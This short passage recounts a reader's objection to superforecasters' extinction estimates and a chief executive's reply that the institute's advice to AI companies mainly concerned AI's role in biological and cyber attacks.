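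Another reader told the chief executive that the superforecasters had reached the wrong answer, however reasonable their methods. The reader called their 1% estimate for human extinction caused by AI "ludicrous" and thought no one should base decisions on it, but 1% was actually their median for extinction from all causes. The reader also feared that the institute's advice had made AI companies' policies worse. The chief executive answered that the advice had mostly been about AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree, so the companies may never have had to choose between the two groups' estimates of extinction.
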